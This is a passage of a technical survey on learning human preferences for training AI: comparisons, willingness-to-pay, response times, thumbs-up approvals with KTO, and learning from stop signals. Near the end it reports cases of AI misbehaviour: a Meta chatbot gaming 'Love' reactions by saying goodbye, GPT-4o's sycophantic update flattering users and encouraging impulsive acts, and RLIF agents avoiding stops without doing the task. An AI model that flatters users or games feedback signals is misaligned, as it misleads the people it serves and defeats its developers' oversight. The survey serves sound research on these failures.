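One change is to ask some people the same question twice. When people firmly disagree, two different people contradict each other half the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. When everyone wavers or guesses, a person contradicts themselves as often as they contradict someone else. The other change is to let people decline to choose, which separates guessing from wavering. In simulations, a method that had only forced choices picked the right response little more often than chance, while one that also had both kinds of extra data picked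 it reliably. The researchers did not test the method on real people.

### What is lost by pooling people

Whitfill and Slocum consider the preferences of a single developer. When the goal is to serve many people, the trade-offs are between people instead of prompts, and strength still matters because a large benefit to a few may outweigh a small benefit to many. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much value a method loses by its distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people get, on average, half the value they could have had.

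Suppose each person gives every response a value between 0 and 1, and everyone answers according to Bradley–Terry with the same β of 10. Suppose also that 31.6% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 68.4% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose A and the majority choose it 27% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses tie with each other. Every comparison is therefore an even split, although A's average value is 0.32 and that of the others is 0.07.

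A's advantage doesn't show in the votes because choice frequencies level off as preferences get stronger. The minority care ten times as much as the majority, but their votes are only about twice as lopsided. If each person answers one question, the votes cannot distinguish A from the other responses, and a method choosing among many responses will almost certainly miss A.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person answers once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

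(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is 5 when β is 10. It grows with β because people who make fewer mistakes reveal less about how much they care. The usual procedure, which fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, can do worse. Its distortion can be roughly β or more, and can grow exponentially with β if the trained model must stay close to its starting point. In that case the model may have to choose between two responses that people rarely compared, and the reward model is least accurate on such pairs.

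Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. Its worst-case distortion matches the lower bound, so no method can guarantee less from the same data.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) identifies another bias in the usual procedure. When people's objectives are weighted sums of features and the features follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit recovers an average of their objectives weighted toward people who are uncertain. A person's influence depends on p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing one of the options. On a typical question, someone who picks one option 95% of the time has about a fifth of the influence of someone who picks each option half the time. If people are confident because they care more, a developer would want to give them more influence, not less.

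These bounds describe the worst case, and the loss may be much smaller in practice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the results against ratings that had been held back. Ordinary Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. A version that used each person's group memberships reduced this to 1.08. Knowing someone's group helps most when the group's members have similar preferences.

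#### Repeating the question

A developer can recover each person's strength of preference by asking the same person the same question several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats it takes to rank options by their average value.

The obvious method uses the log-odds of each person's answers to estimate the gap in value they see between the two options, then averages these gaps. If someone chooses the same option every time, their estimated gap is infinite. Capping the estimates keeps them finite but biases them downwards. The number of answers needed from each person then grows with the inverse square of the difference between the options' average values, so a difference ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many answers.

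Aiyer and Shao's solution is to replace the logarithm with a sum of fractions. Someone who chooses the first option W times out of d gets an estimated gap, when β = 1, of

(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(d − W)),

where a sum with no terms is zero. Choosing it five times out of five gives 2.28. For people with a true gap of 1, the average estimate is 0.46 with one answer each and 0.93 with five. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/difference. The researchers prove that no method can do fundamentally better. They also give a version that varies the number of repeats at random, which used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person and task on average in simulations. The number of people needed still grows with the inverse square of the difference.

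Existing data rarely include the repeated answers to one question that this method needs. One Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or fewer than three each on average, and those votes were not repeats of one question. The method also requires a known β and independent answers. Someone who remembers their first answer may give it again, in which case the repeats add no information.

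### Gambles and known weights

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles can reveal strength of preference without anyone having to put a number on it. Recall drafts A, B and C, which the reader values at 7.2, 7.0 and 6.8. Now offer the reader a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The reader is indifferent when

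p = (7.0 − 6.8) / (7.2 − 6.8) = 0.5,

so B lies exactly halfway between A and C. Binary search finds p to within 1/128 in seven answers, if the reader makes no mistakes.

Gambles have to span several prompts to solve the developer's problem. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two developers can agree about every gamble between responses to the same prompt and still disagree about how much each prompt matters. A suitable question would offer a choice between a guaranteed improvement worth 0.2 on one prompt and a chance of avoiding the medical error on another. The first developer is indifferent between the two when the chance is 1 in 500. Thirteen error-free answers would locate that chance to within about 0.0001, whereas measuring the same gap from choice frequencies would take more than 10⁴⁵ answers.

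This works only if people's choices between gambles are consistent. In particular, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both gambles must not change which one they prefer. People may also find it hard to say whether they would accept a chance of 1 in 500 but refuse 1 in 600. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between gambles as future work but did not test them.

Preferences between gambles still don't determine the overall scale of the weights. Including a term whose weight is already known can fix the scale, as in some methods for teaching robots. If the reader's known weight on tone is 0.2, and comparisons show that accuracy matters three times as much, the weight on accuracy is 0.6.

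### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option by a set amount. The evidence builds up at a rate equal to the gap in value. With suitable units, and counting a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1, the model implies that

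gap = average choice / average time.

Response times help most when choices are nearly unanimous. With a gap of 5, people choose the better option 99.995% of the time and take 0.2 units of time on average. With a gap of 10, they choose it practically always and take 0.1 units. The choice frequencies are almost indistinguishable, but the average time halves. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the gaps, while the error from using choices and response times together grows far more slowly. They tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task about preferences between images.

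The model covers only the time spent deciding, so researchers have to subtract the time spent reading or looking at the options. For long reports, reading probably takes up most of the total time. The model also assumes that everyone has the same objective, apart from differences that the features describe.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make weaker assumptions. Because some people are slower than others, they compare response times only within a group, such as one person's answers. They sort the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and train a reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. On synthetic data with simulated times, their method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. Their experiment with language models measured preference strength by agreement between annotators instead of response times, so it does not show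 that response times work for text.

How quickly someone chooses may also depend on how easy the difference is to see. A spelling mistake can take a second to spot, while a wrong dose in a fluent medical answer may take minutes. A method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would then give the spelling mistake more weight.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference directly, by showing people two responses to a prompt and asking the most they would pay to get the better one. Money has a familiar scale, on which $5 is worth five times as much as $1, so it serves as the term of known weight. They prove that accurate answers covering every prompt and response would always identify the best available model, if people value each extra dollar equally.

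The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, on prompts from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. Labellers did not have to pay the amounts they named, and for some judgements they gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. To put the labellers on a common scale, the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. The labellers said that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing, but the researchers did not measure this systematically. On a small set of questions given to several labellers, agreement was about 67%.

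The amounts seem sensible in the two examples that Whitfill and Slocum print. One labeller valued replacing a bare error message with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34. In the other example, both responses explained the nuclear family accurately, and the more formal and informative one was worth only 0.13 more.

To test whether the willingness-to-pay amounts were more than noise, the researchers trained one language model on the amounts and another on the choices alone with DPO. The first model's squared error on held-out pairs was 55.92% lower. However, they measured the error against willingness to pay, which only the first model had learned to predict. The result shows that the amounts follow a pattern a model can learn, but not that they measure what matters to people.

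A test with whole models provides better evidence. Labellers judged responses to three prompts, then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for DPO, which uses only the choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the amounts gave the right answer 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. Choices alone were usually enough, but using the amounts avoided many of the remaining mistakes. The researchers had piloted several versions and expanded one that looked promising, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated.

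They also simulated the person with an existing reward model. Training on the exact gaps between its scores gave 50% more reward than training on its choices, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This indicates how much strength of preference could help if people reported it without error.

Finally, they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real judgements. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favoured the response the labeller preferred. Another AI system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style. Arena-Hard measures how often a model's responses beat GPT-4's, and the last three rows show results on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

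| Measure | Choices only (DPO) | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| MMLU | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| AGIEval | 30.5% | 30.6% |

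The amounts shifted the model's effort from style to substance, which fits the theory. But the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. The 55% relative improvement on Arena-Hard is only about two percentage points, and on the first measure both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The results also depended heavily on the training penalty for straying from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the first row became 50.0% against 65.0%. With a stronger one, both methods scored 34.0%.

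### When a rough figure is enough

People may not need to say exactly how much better one option is than another. Lazzati and Metelli propose finding the largest loss each choice could bring under any objective that remains possible, then making the choice for which that loss is smallest. Suppose a developer must choose between models A and B, knowing only that A's response is better on one prompt and B's is better on two, with every gap somewhere between 0 and 100. Choosing A could lose up to 200, if both gaps in B's favor are 100 and the gap in A's favor is 0. Choosing B could lose at most 100, so the rule selects B, which is the wrong model for anyone who cares about the medical error.

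Now suppose a labeller marks each improvement as minor, worth at most 1, or major, worth at least 10. B's two minor improvements are worth at most 2 together, and A's one major improvement is worth at least 10, so A is better whatever the exact values are.

Some preference datasets include grades of this kind. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats them as ordered categories instead of adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula by an arbitrary amount for each grade. Its reward models predicted the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum object that grades can't be added up, because a grade of 5 isn't necessarily worth five grades of 1. This matters when many small improvements compete with a few large ones. If a major improvement is worth 10 and a minor one could be worth anything up to 1, we can't tell from the grades whether the major one outweighs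 twenty minor ones, so someone has to ask how much the minor ones are worth.

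## Yes-or-no approvals

An approval shows whether an outcome's value is above a person's private threshold, which a comparison does not show. If three readers value one draft at 6.6 and another at 6.0, all three prefer the first, but a reader with a threshold of 5 approves both, one with a threshold of 7 approves neither, and one with a threshold of 6.3 approves only the first.

Approvals reveal little about order, however. If the reader approves one draft and refuses another, the approved one must be better. In the running example, this gives the same inequality as the comparison did, 2a + t > 4b. Two approvals or two refusals give no such inequality. Approving four of nine reports reveals the order of 4 × 5 = 20 of the 36 pairs, the most any split can reveal, while approving all nine reveals the order of none.

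If the objective is a weighted sum, approvals can reveal more than this. Suppose the threshold is 6.3 and every draft has 6 for tone. The reader approves a draft with 3 for brevity if it scores above 7.5 for accuracy, and a draft with 6 for brevity if it scores above 6.5 for accuracy. Three points of brevity therefore make up for one point of accuracy, so a/b = 3. We can also use that ratio to rank drafts the reader has approved. The scale of the weights remains unknown, because a reader with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 3.15 would give the same answer about every draft.

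### Moving the threshold by a known amount

As with comparisons, a term of known weight, such as money, can fix the scale. Suppose the reader has to pay for drafts, and each dollar is worth 0.1 units of value. The reader will buy the first draft for anything up to $3, and will take the second only if paid at least $3. So the first draft is worth $6 more than the second, or 0.6 units. The private threshold cancels out, and the reader only has to accept or refuse each offer.

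Engineers face the same problem with cheap sensors that record only whether a measurement is positive or negative. One-bit compressed sensing studies how to reconstruct a signal from such readings. The unknown signal corresponds to the reader's weights, and each reading is the sign of a known weighted sum of the signal's components. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) proves that the signs reveal the signal's direction, meaning the ratios between its components, but not its magnitude.

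In *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*, Knudson, Saab and Ward (2014) recover the magnitude by adding a different known shift to each sum before taking its sign. They treat the shift as an extra feature whose weight is known to be 1. Suppose the signs show that the weights on accuracy, brevity, tone and the shift are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 : 5. Dividing by 5 makes the shift's weight 1 and the others 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In principle, the same method can recover a private threshold as one more unknown.

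They also show that a single fixed threshold is enough if its value is known and isn't zero. Suppose the features vary independently around zero, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The values of the drafts then follow a normal distribution too, and its standard deviation is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), which is 0.66 for this reader. With a threshold of 0.5, the reader refuses 77% of drafts. If the weights were twice as large, values would be more spread out and the reader would refuse only 65%. The share of refusals therefore reveals the size of the weights:

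size = threshold / Φ⁻¹(share refused),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The number of answers this needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

The formula works for a sensor because an engineer sets its threshold. The reader's threshold is unknown, and the refusal rate alone can't determine the scale of the weights, because the reader would still refuse 77% if the weights and the threshold both doubled.

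### How many approvals it takes

Often the goal is only to predict which drafts the reader would approve. The learner has a large pool of drafts, chooses which ones to ask about, and aims to mispredict at most a fraction ε of the pool.

Learning which drafts a reader would approve is easy if the drafts differ in only one feature. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active classification with comparison queries* that binary search can then determine the reader's answer for all n drafts in at most log₂ n + 2 questions, or about 12 for 1,000 drafts. With two features it can be much harder. Suppose the drafts form a circle when plotted by accuracy and brevity. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so if the reader refuses only one draft, the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them to find it. A line can also separate any arc containing a share ε of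 the drafts, so if the reader refuses only the drafts in such an arc, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε questions to avoid missing it.

The circle is a worst case. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, consider drafts spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, one for each feature. They prove that approvals alone require at least on the order of

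(1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1))

questions. Each tenfold reduction in error multiplies this bound by about 2.2 with two features, 3.2 with three and 9.5 with a hundred.

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the threshold. Hopkins and colleagues cite an earlier result that approvals alone are enough to learn a boundary quickly if it is known to pass through the centre of the data and the data are reasonably well spread. The learner then knows where to find both approvals and refusals. If the reader might approve almost everything, the learner must first find something the reader would refuse.

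#### Adding comparisons

Comparisons help the learner extrapolate. Suppose again that all drafts have the same tone. The reader approves a draft that scores 8 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and prefers one that scores 7 and 5. Giving up one point of accuracy for four points of brevity therefore improved the draft, and with a weighted sum the same exchange always does. Repeating it gives a draft that scores 6 and 9, which must be better still, so the reader would approve it too. The learner could not infer this from approvals of the first two drafts alone, because the boundary could lie between the second and the third.

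Kane and colleagues turn this into a method for two features:

1. Pick 30 drafts at random and ask whether the reader approves each one.
2. Use comparisons to find the worst approved draft and the best refused one. This takes at most 30 more questions.
3. Draw the smallest convex shape around the approved drafts. Two of its edges meet at the worst approved draft, and moving along either edge away from that draft never lowers the value. The learner can therefore mark everything in the wedge between those directions as approved. The same reasoning gives a wedge of refusals, starting from the best refused draft.
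4. Repeat with the drafts that remain.

Each round has at least a 50% chance of settling half the remaining drafts. A pool of a million drafts would need about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 questions, while using approvals alone could require close to a million questions.

### Inference dimension

Kane and colleagues use a quantity they call the inference dimension to explain when such shortcuts exist. It is the smallest number k such that, in any set of k drafts, there is always at least one draft for which we can infer whether the reader would approve it from the answers about the others.

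With one feature, the dimension is 3. Suppose a higher score is better and the reader judges drafts with scores of 4, 6 and 8. If the reader gives the same answer about 4 and 8, the answer about 6 must match. If the reader refuses 4 and approves 8, the answer about 6 determines one of the others, since approving 6 implies approving 8, and refusing 6 implies refusing 4. With two features and comparisons, the dimension is exactly 5. A simple argument shows that it is at most 7, because any seven drafts include four with the same answer, and comparisons among three of those four determine the answer about the fourth.

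If the inference dimension is k, a learner can work out whether each of n drafts would be approved with on the order of k log k log n questions. The number of questions therefore grows only as log(1/ε) when the dimension is finite, but is at least on the order of 1/ε in the worst case when it is infinite.

With three or more features, it is infinite. In two dimensions, two edges are enough to describe the wedge at the worst approved draft, but in three dimensions the corresponding cone can have any number of edges. Kane and colleagues construct sets of drafts in which the reader either refuses everything or approves exactly one, and answers about the other drafts never show whether the reader approves a particular draft. Every draft must therefore appear in at least one question. Since a question involves at most two drafts, 1,000 drafts require at least 500 questions.

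A learner can avoid this result under any of several conditions:

- **The drafts have short descriptions.** If B bits are enough to describe each draft, on the order of B log n questions suffice, apart from smaller factors. For example, 20 yes-or-no features allow about a million different drafts. Approvals alone could require a question about every one, but with comparisons the number grows roughly with the square of 20.
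- **No draft is too close to the threshold.** The number of questions then grows with d × log(1/η) × log n, where η is the distance in value from the threshold to the closest draft, divided by the distance to the farthest. Because η enters through a logarithm, even a tiny gap helps. The dependence on d is unavoidable, which matters for language models with thousands of features.
- **The drafts are well spread.** Hopkins and colleagues prove that about d × log(1/ε) questions are enough for a broad family of distributions that includes the normal distribution. This is close to the minimum for yes-or-no questions of any kind.

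Comparisons help this much only if the learner can also choose which drafts to ask about. Hopkins and colleagues show that when someone else picks the drafts at random, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples, even with both approvals and comparisons.

Adding comparisons helps more when wrong predictions are unacceptable and the learner must leave a draft undecided unless certain of the answer. If drafts are spread evenly through a ball, the number of questions needed with approvals alone grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of features and ε is the share of drafts left undecided. With ten features, reducing that share tenfold multiplies the bound by about 32,000. With comparisons as well, the number of questions grows roughly with d × log²(1/ε).

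These methods treat every answer as correct, so they fail if one is wrong. In *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) allow for errors and assume that a person asked the same question twice will repeat the same mistake. They use many unreliable comparisons to sort the drafts approximately, select a small set whose answers are very likely to be right, and draw conclusions only from that set.

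### Training language models on approvals

Chatbot developers can collect approvals easily because users click thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons during ordinary use. However, the standard training methods required two responses to the same prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that needs only one response, labeled desirable or undesirable. They named it Kahneman–Tversky Optimization after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

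For each response, KTO calculates

r = log(probability under the model being trained / probability under the starting model).

It compares r with a reference point z, the average of r over the responses the model currently gives. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) and the default settings, the loss to be minimised is

- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable response,
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable one.

Here β controls how quickly the loss levels off. If β = 0.1, z = 2 and r = 12, the loss is 0.27 for a desirable response and 0.73 for an undesirable one. Training therefore makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. If the model drifts indiscriminately from its starting point, z rises along with r and the loss on desirable responses doesn't fall.

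The reference point serves as the reader's threshold, but KTO calculates it from the model rather than from anything the person reports. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that people's real reference points probably depend too much on the responses they have judged recently, so their private thresholds would shift.

#### Why approvals can replace pairs

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why this kind of training works. A model that accurately predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a score must give high scores to approved responses and low scores to rejected ones, so it will also predict comparisons between them. They prove that the loss on the yes-or-no labels is always greater than the DPO loss on the corresponding pairs, so reducing the yes-or-no loss also limits the DPO loss.

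The two losses can differ widely if the threshold is wrong. If the approved response scores 3 and the refused one scores 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. With a threshold of 0, the yes-or-no loss is 1.36, mostly because the refused response scores above the threshold. Moving the threshold to 2, halfway between the scores, reduces this loss to 0.63. Jung and colleagues therefore set the threshold midway between the average scores of approved and refused responses, and update it during training.

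Yes-or-no approvals can introduce a bias that comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most approvals will be for writing and most rejections for code. A model could then predict the labels from the topic without learning what makes a response good. One remedy is to give more weight to rejections on the kinds of prompt that usually receive approvals.

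#### Unpaired labels against pairs

In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Another model still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable responses. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO model's responses beat the reference responses 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the DPO model's, a difference within the margin of error.

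Later comparisons have been less favourable to KTO. Jung and colleagues found that it improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models of four sizes with the same software and data. The table shows the models' scores on GSM8K.

| Parameters | KTO | DPO |
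|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| 3 billion | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| 7 billion | 80.2% | 83.9% |

The 3-billion-parameter models scored badly mainly because they gave answers in the wrong format. Neither KTO nor DPO is consistently better, and Li estimates that the choice of loss function typically makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data that are already yes-or-no, and expect DPO to do better on pairs with few errors or contradictions. KTO largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit, which helps if they are mislabelled but hurts if their labels are correct.

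These experiments show that a model can learn from labels without pairs, but not how well people's approvals work or whether a thumbs-up reflects the developer's objective. Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels by splitting pairs, calling the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable, even though both might have been good or both bad. Jung and colleagues counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Li used a model's own attempts at mathematics problems.

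### When approvals measure something else

Meta used real approvals from users of its Meta AI chatbot to train a reward model (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The model predicts which responses will receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers treated all the others as negative examples, although most users who don't react have probably expressed no opinion.

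The reward model was trained to predict Love reactions, and across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of those reactions. Han and colleagues then trained chatbots on a mix of this score and separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Giving the Love score a small weight increased Love reactions by 9.7% and reduced the helpfulness score by 4%. A weight three times as large increased Love reactions by 28% and reduced the helpfulness score by 16%.

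Users often add a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained chatbot learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every message, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false.

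A better-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes, including some to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its explanation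 an early assessment and did not publish a test of the thumbs data alone, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy that data caused.

The checks before release didn't prevent the mistake. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users also went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so if users approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do better in training and in the trial. Collecting more clicks would not have exposed the problem. The trials also use side-by-side comparisons, which could have the same bias if users prefer to be flattered. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

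## Stop signals

A stop shows that a behaviour shouldn't continue, but not what should replace it. If a reader stops an AI system on page ten of a draft, the draft may have needed a different outline, or it may only have needed to end on page eight. People usually stop a system to prevent damage rather than to teach it anything.

A common way to learn from stops is to train the system to avoid them. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for all others, then maximise the total with ordinary reinforcement learning. They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has noticed a real problem, but a car that copies the driver will only learn to brake at the last moment. A car trained to avoid the intervention has to stay out of such situations.

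With a person supervising, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate in about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. The person could take over for a few steps as well as stop the robot, so the robot had more than stops to learn from. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier navigation system that used only stops, predicting where a person would stop the robot and avoiding those places.

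How well the method works depends on when the supervisor intervenes. In one simulation, a two-legged robot learned to walk from a supervisor who walked badly. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the robot scored 103 when the supervisor intervened after clearly bad actions and 19 when the interventions were random.

### The behaviours that avoid every stop

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain when avoiding stops is enough to learn a task. They describe each policy by its state-action visitation, which is the share of its time that it spends taking each action in each state. Later steps count for less:

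d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps from t = 0, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. To find a policy's average reward, we multiply each share by the reward for that action in that state and add the results. Using the chance of a stop in place of the reward gives the policy's stop rate.

Suppose a drafting system has one state and three actions for each paragraph: write something useful, write filler or invent a source. A policy sets the share of paragraphs that gets each action. The three shares add up to 1, so the achievable visitations form a triangle with one action at each corner. If the reader stops the system whenever it invents a source, the stop rate is zero for every policy on the edge between "useful" and "filler", including one that writes only filler.

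With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions. The stop rate is a weighted sum of the shares, so the visitations with the lowest rate always form a face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge or something larger. Avoiding stops confines the system to this face but doesn't determine where on it the system should be, and further stops of the same kind can't determine that either.

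Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two behaviours on the face:

largest value of Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) × r(s, a), for any d and d′ on the face.

A smaller difference means the supervisor is more informative. If a useful paragraph is worth 1 and filler is worth 0, the difference along the edge is 1. If the reader also stops the system for writing filler, only the "useful" corner remains and the difference is 0. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate the difference, so it helps explain why a method works or fails, but the designer can't use it as a check during training.

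At one extreme, a supervisor stops every departure from the best action. Only one distribution of visited states and actions then avoids all stops, so avoiding them is enough to learn the best policy. At the other extreme, a supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, which leaves almost every policy available. Avoiding stops can also rule out actions that nobody stops. For example, if every continuation of an outline leads to a passage the reader would stop, a writing system has to avoid that outline, even though the reader never objected to it.

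The guarantee that Luo and colleagues prove for RLIF assumes a supervisor close to the first extreme, one who usually intervenes, in any state, when an action is worse than their own by more than a tolerance δ. The learned policy's total reward is then at most δ/(1 − γ) below that of the supervisor's own policy. If γ = 0.99 and each step earns between 0 and 1, the total can reach 100, and a tolerance of 0.01 leaves the learned policy at most 1 below the supervisor's. A supervisor who watches only for a few dangerous actions doesn't meet this assumption.

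### The lander that avoids the ground

Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate the problem in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. In their experiment, a supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. A craft can avoid these stops by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away.

RLIF's reward gave no incentive to land, because every behaviour without stops earns the same reward of 0. Its learning algorithm also gives a small bonus for varied actions, so it favours the most random of these behaviours. In the drafting example, a model trained this way would write useful paragraphs half the time and filler the other half.

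The researchers propose an alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It starts from a prior policy that can already do part of the task, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations, in which someone shows the system what to do. RIFT then maximises the discounted sum, over all steps, of

−(chance of a stop) − ω × KL(new policy ‖ prior policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and ω controls how much that distance matters. With a single state, the solution multiplies each of the prior's probabilities by e^(−chance of a stop/ω) and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the prior writes useful paragraphs 60% of the time, writes filler 20% of the time and invents sources 20% of the time, and the reader always stops invented sources but never stops the rest. With ω = 0.1, RIFT reduces the share of invented sources to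 about 0.001%, and the shares of useful paragraphs and filler rise to 75% and 25%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 1.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that this objective lowers the stop rate unless the prior already has the lowest rate possible. That doesn't guarantee better work, because if the prior wrote filler three times as often as useful paragraphs, the new policy would too. They also prove that, unless a face is a single point, no rule for choosing among its behaviours is right for every objective. Whichever behaviour the rule picks, another is better for some objective.

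### Tests with simulated supervisors

The researchers simulated a supervisor that knew the value of every action and stopped a run when the system's action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. They varied the threshold to change how informative the stops were, using 1, 3 and 5 in Lunar Lander. A low threshold makes the supervisor strict and its stops informative. The researchers trained prior policies of varying quality by imitation, then tested the final policies without a supervisor.

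RLIF did well with strict supervisors and worse with lenient ones, while RIFT improved on the prior with both. The gap between the two methods was largest when the supervisor was lenient and the prior was good, as the theory predicts. RIFT also did better than RLIF in two simulations of robots that walk or run. In one, the robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

People take time to react, so the researchers also delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps. The table shows how often the craft landed successfully.

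| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results for delays of up to 20 steps have margins of error of 16 to 27 percentage points, so the differences among them mean little, but the collapse at a delay of 32 steps is clear. A late stop penalises whatever the craft is doing when the stop arrives, which may be unrelated to the mistake.

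Missed stops harmed RIFT less than false alarms did. If a supervisor misses 90% of the mistakes they should stop, the average penalty for a mistake falls from 1 to 0.1, but it still applies to the mistaken actions. When the supervisor missed 99% of mistakes, RIFT succeeded 95% of the time and RLIF 20%. A false alarm ends a run that was going well, so the system gets no data on what would have come next. With false alarms in 80% of successful-length runs, RIFT succeeded 92% of the time and RLIF 47%. With false alarms in 99% of them, the two did about equally well, at 61% and 59%.

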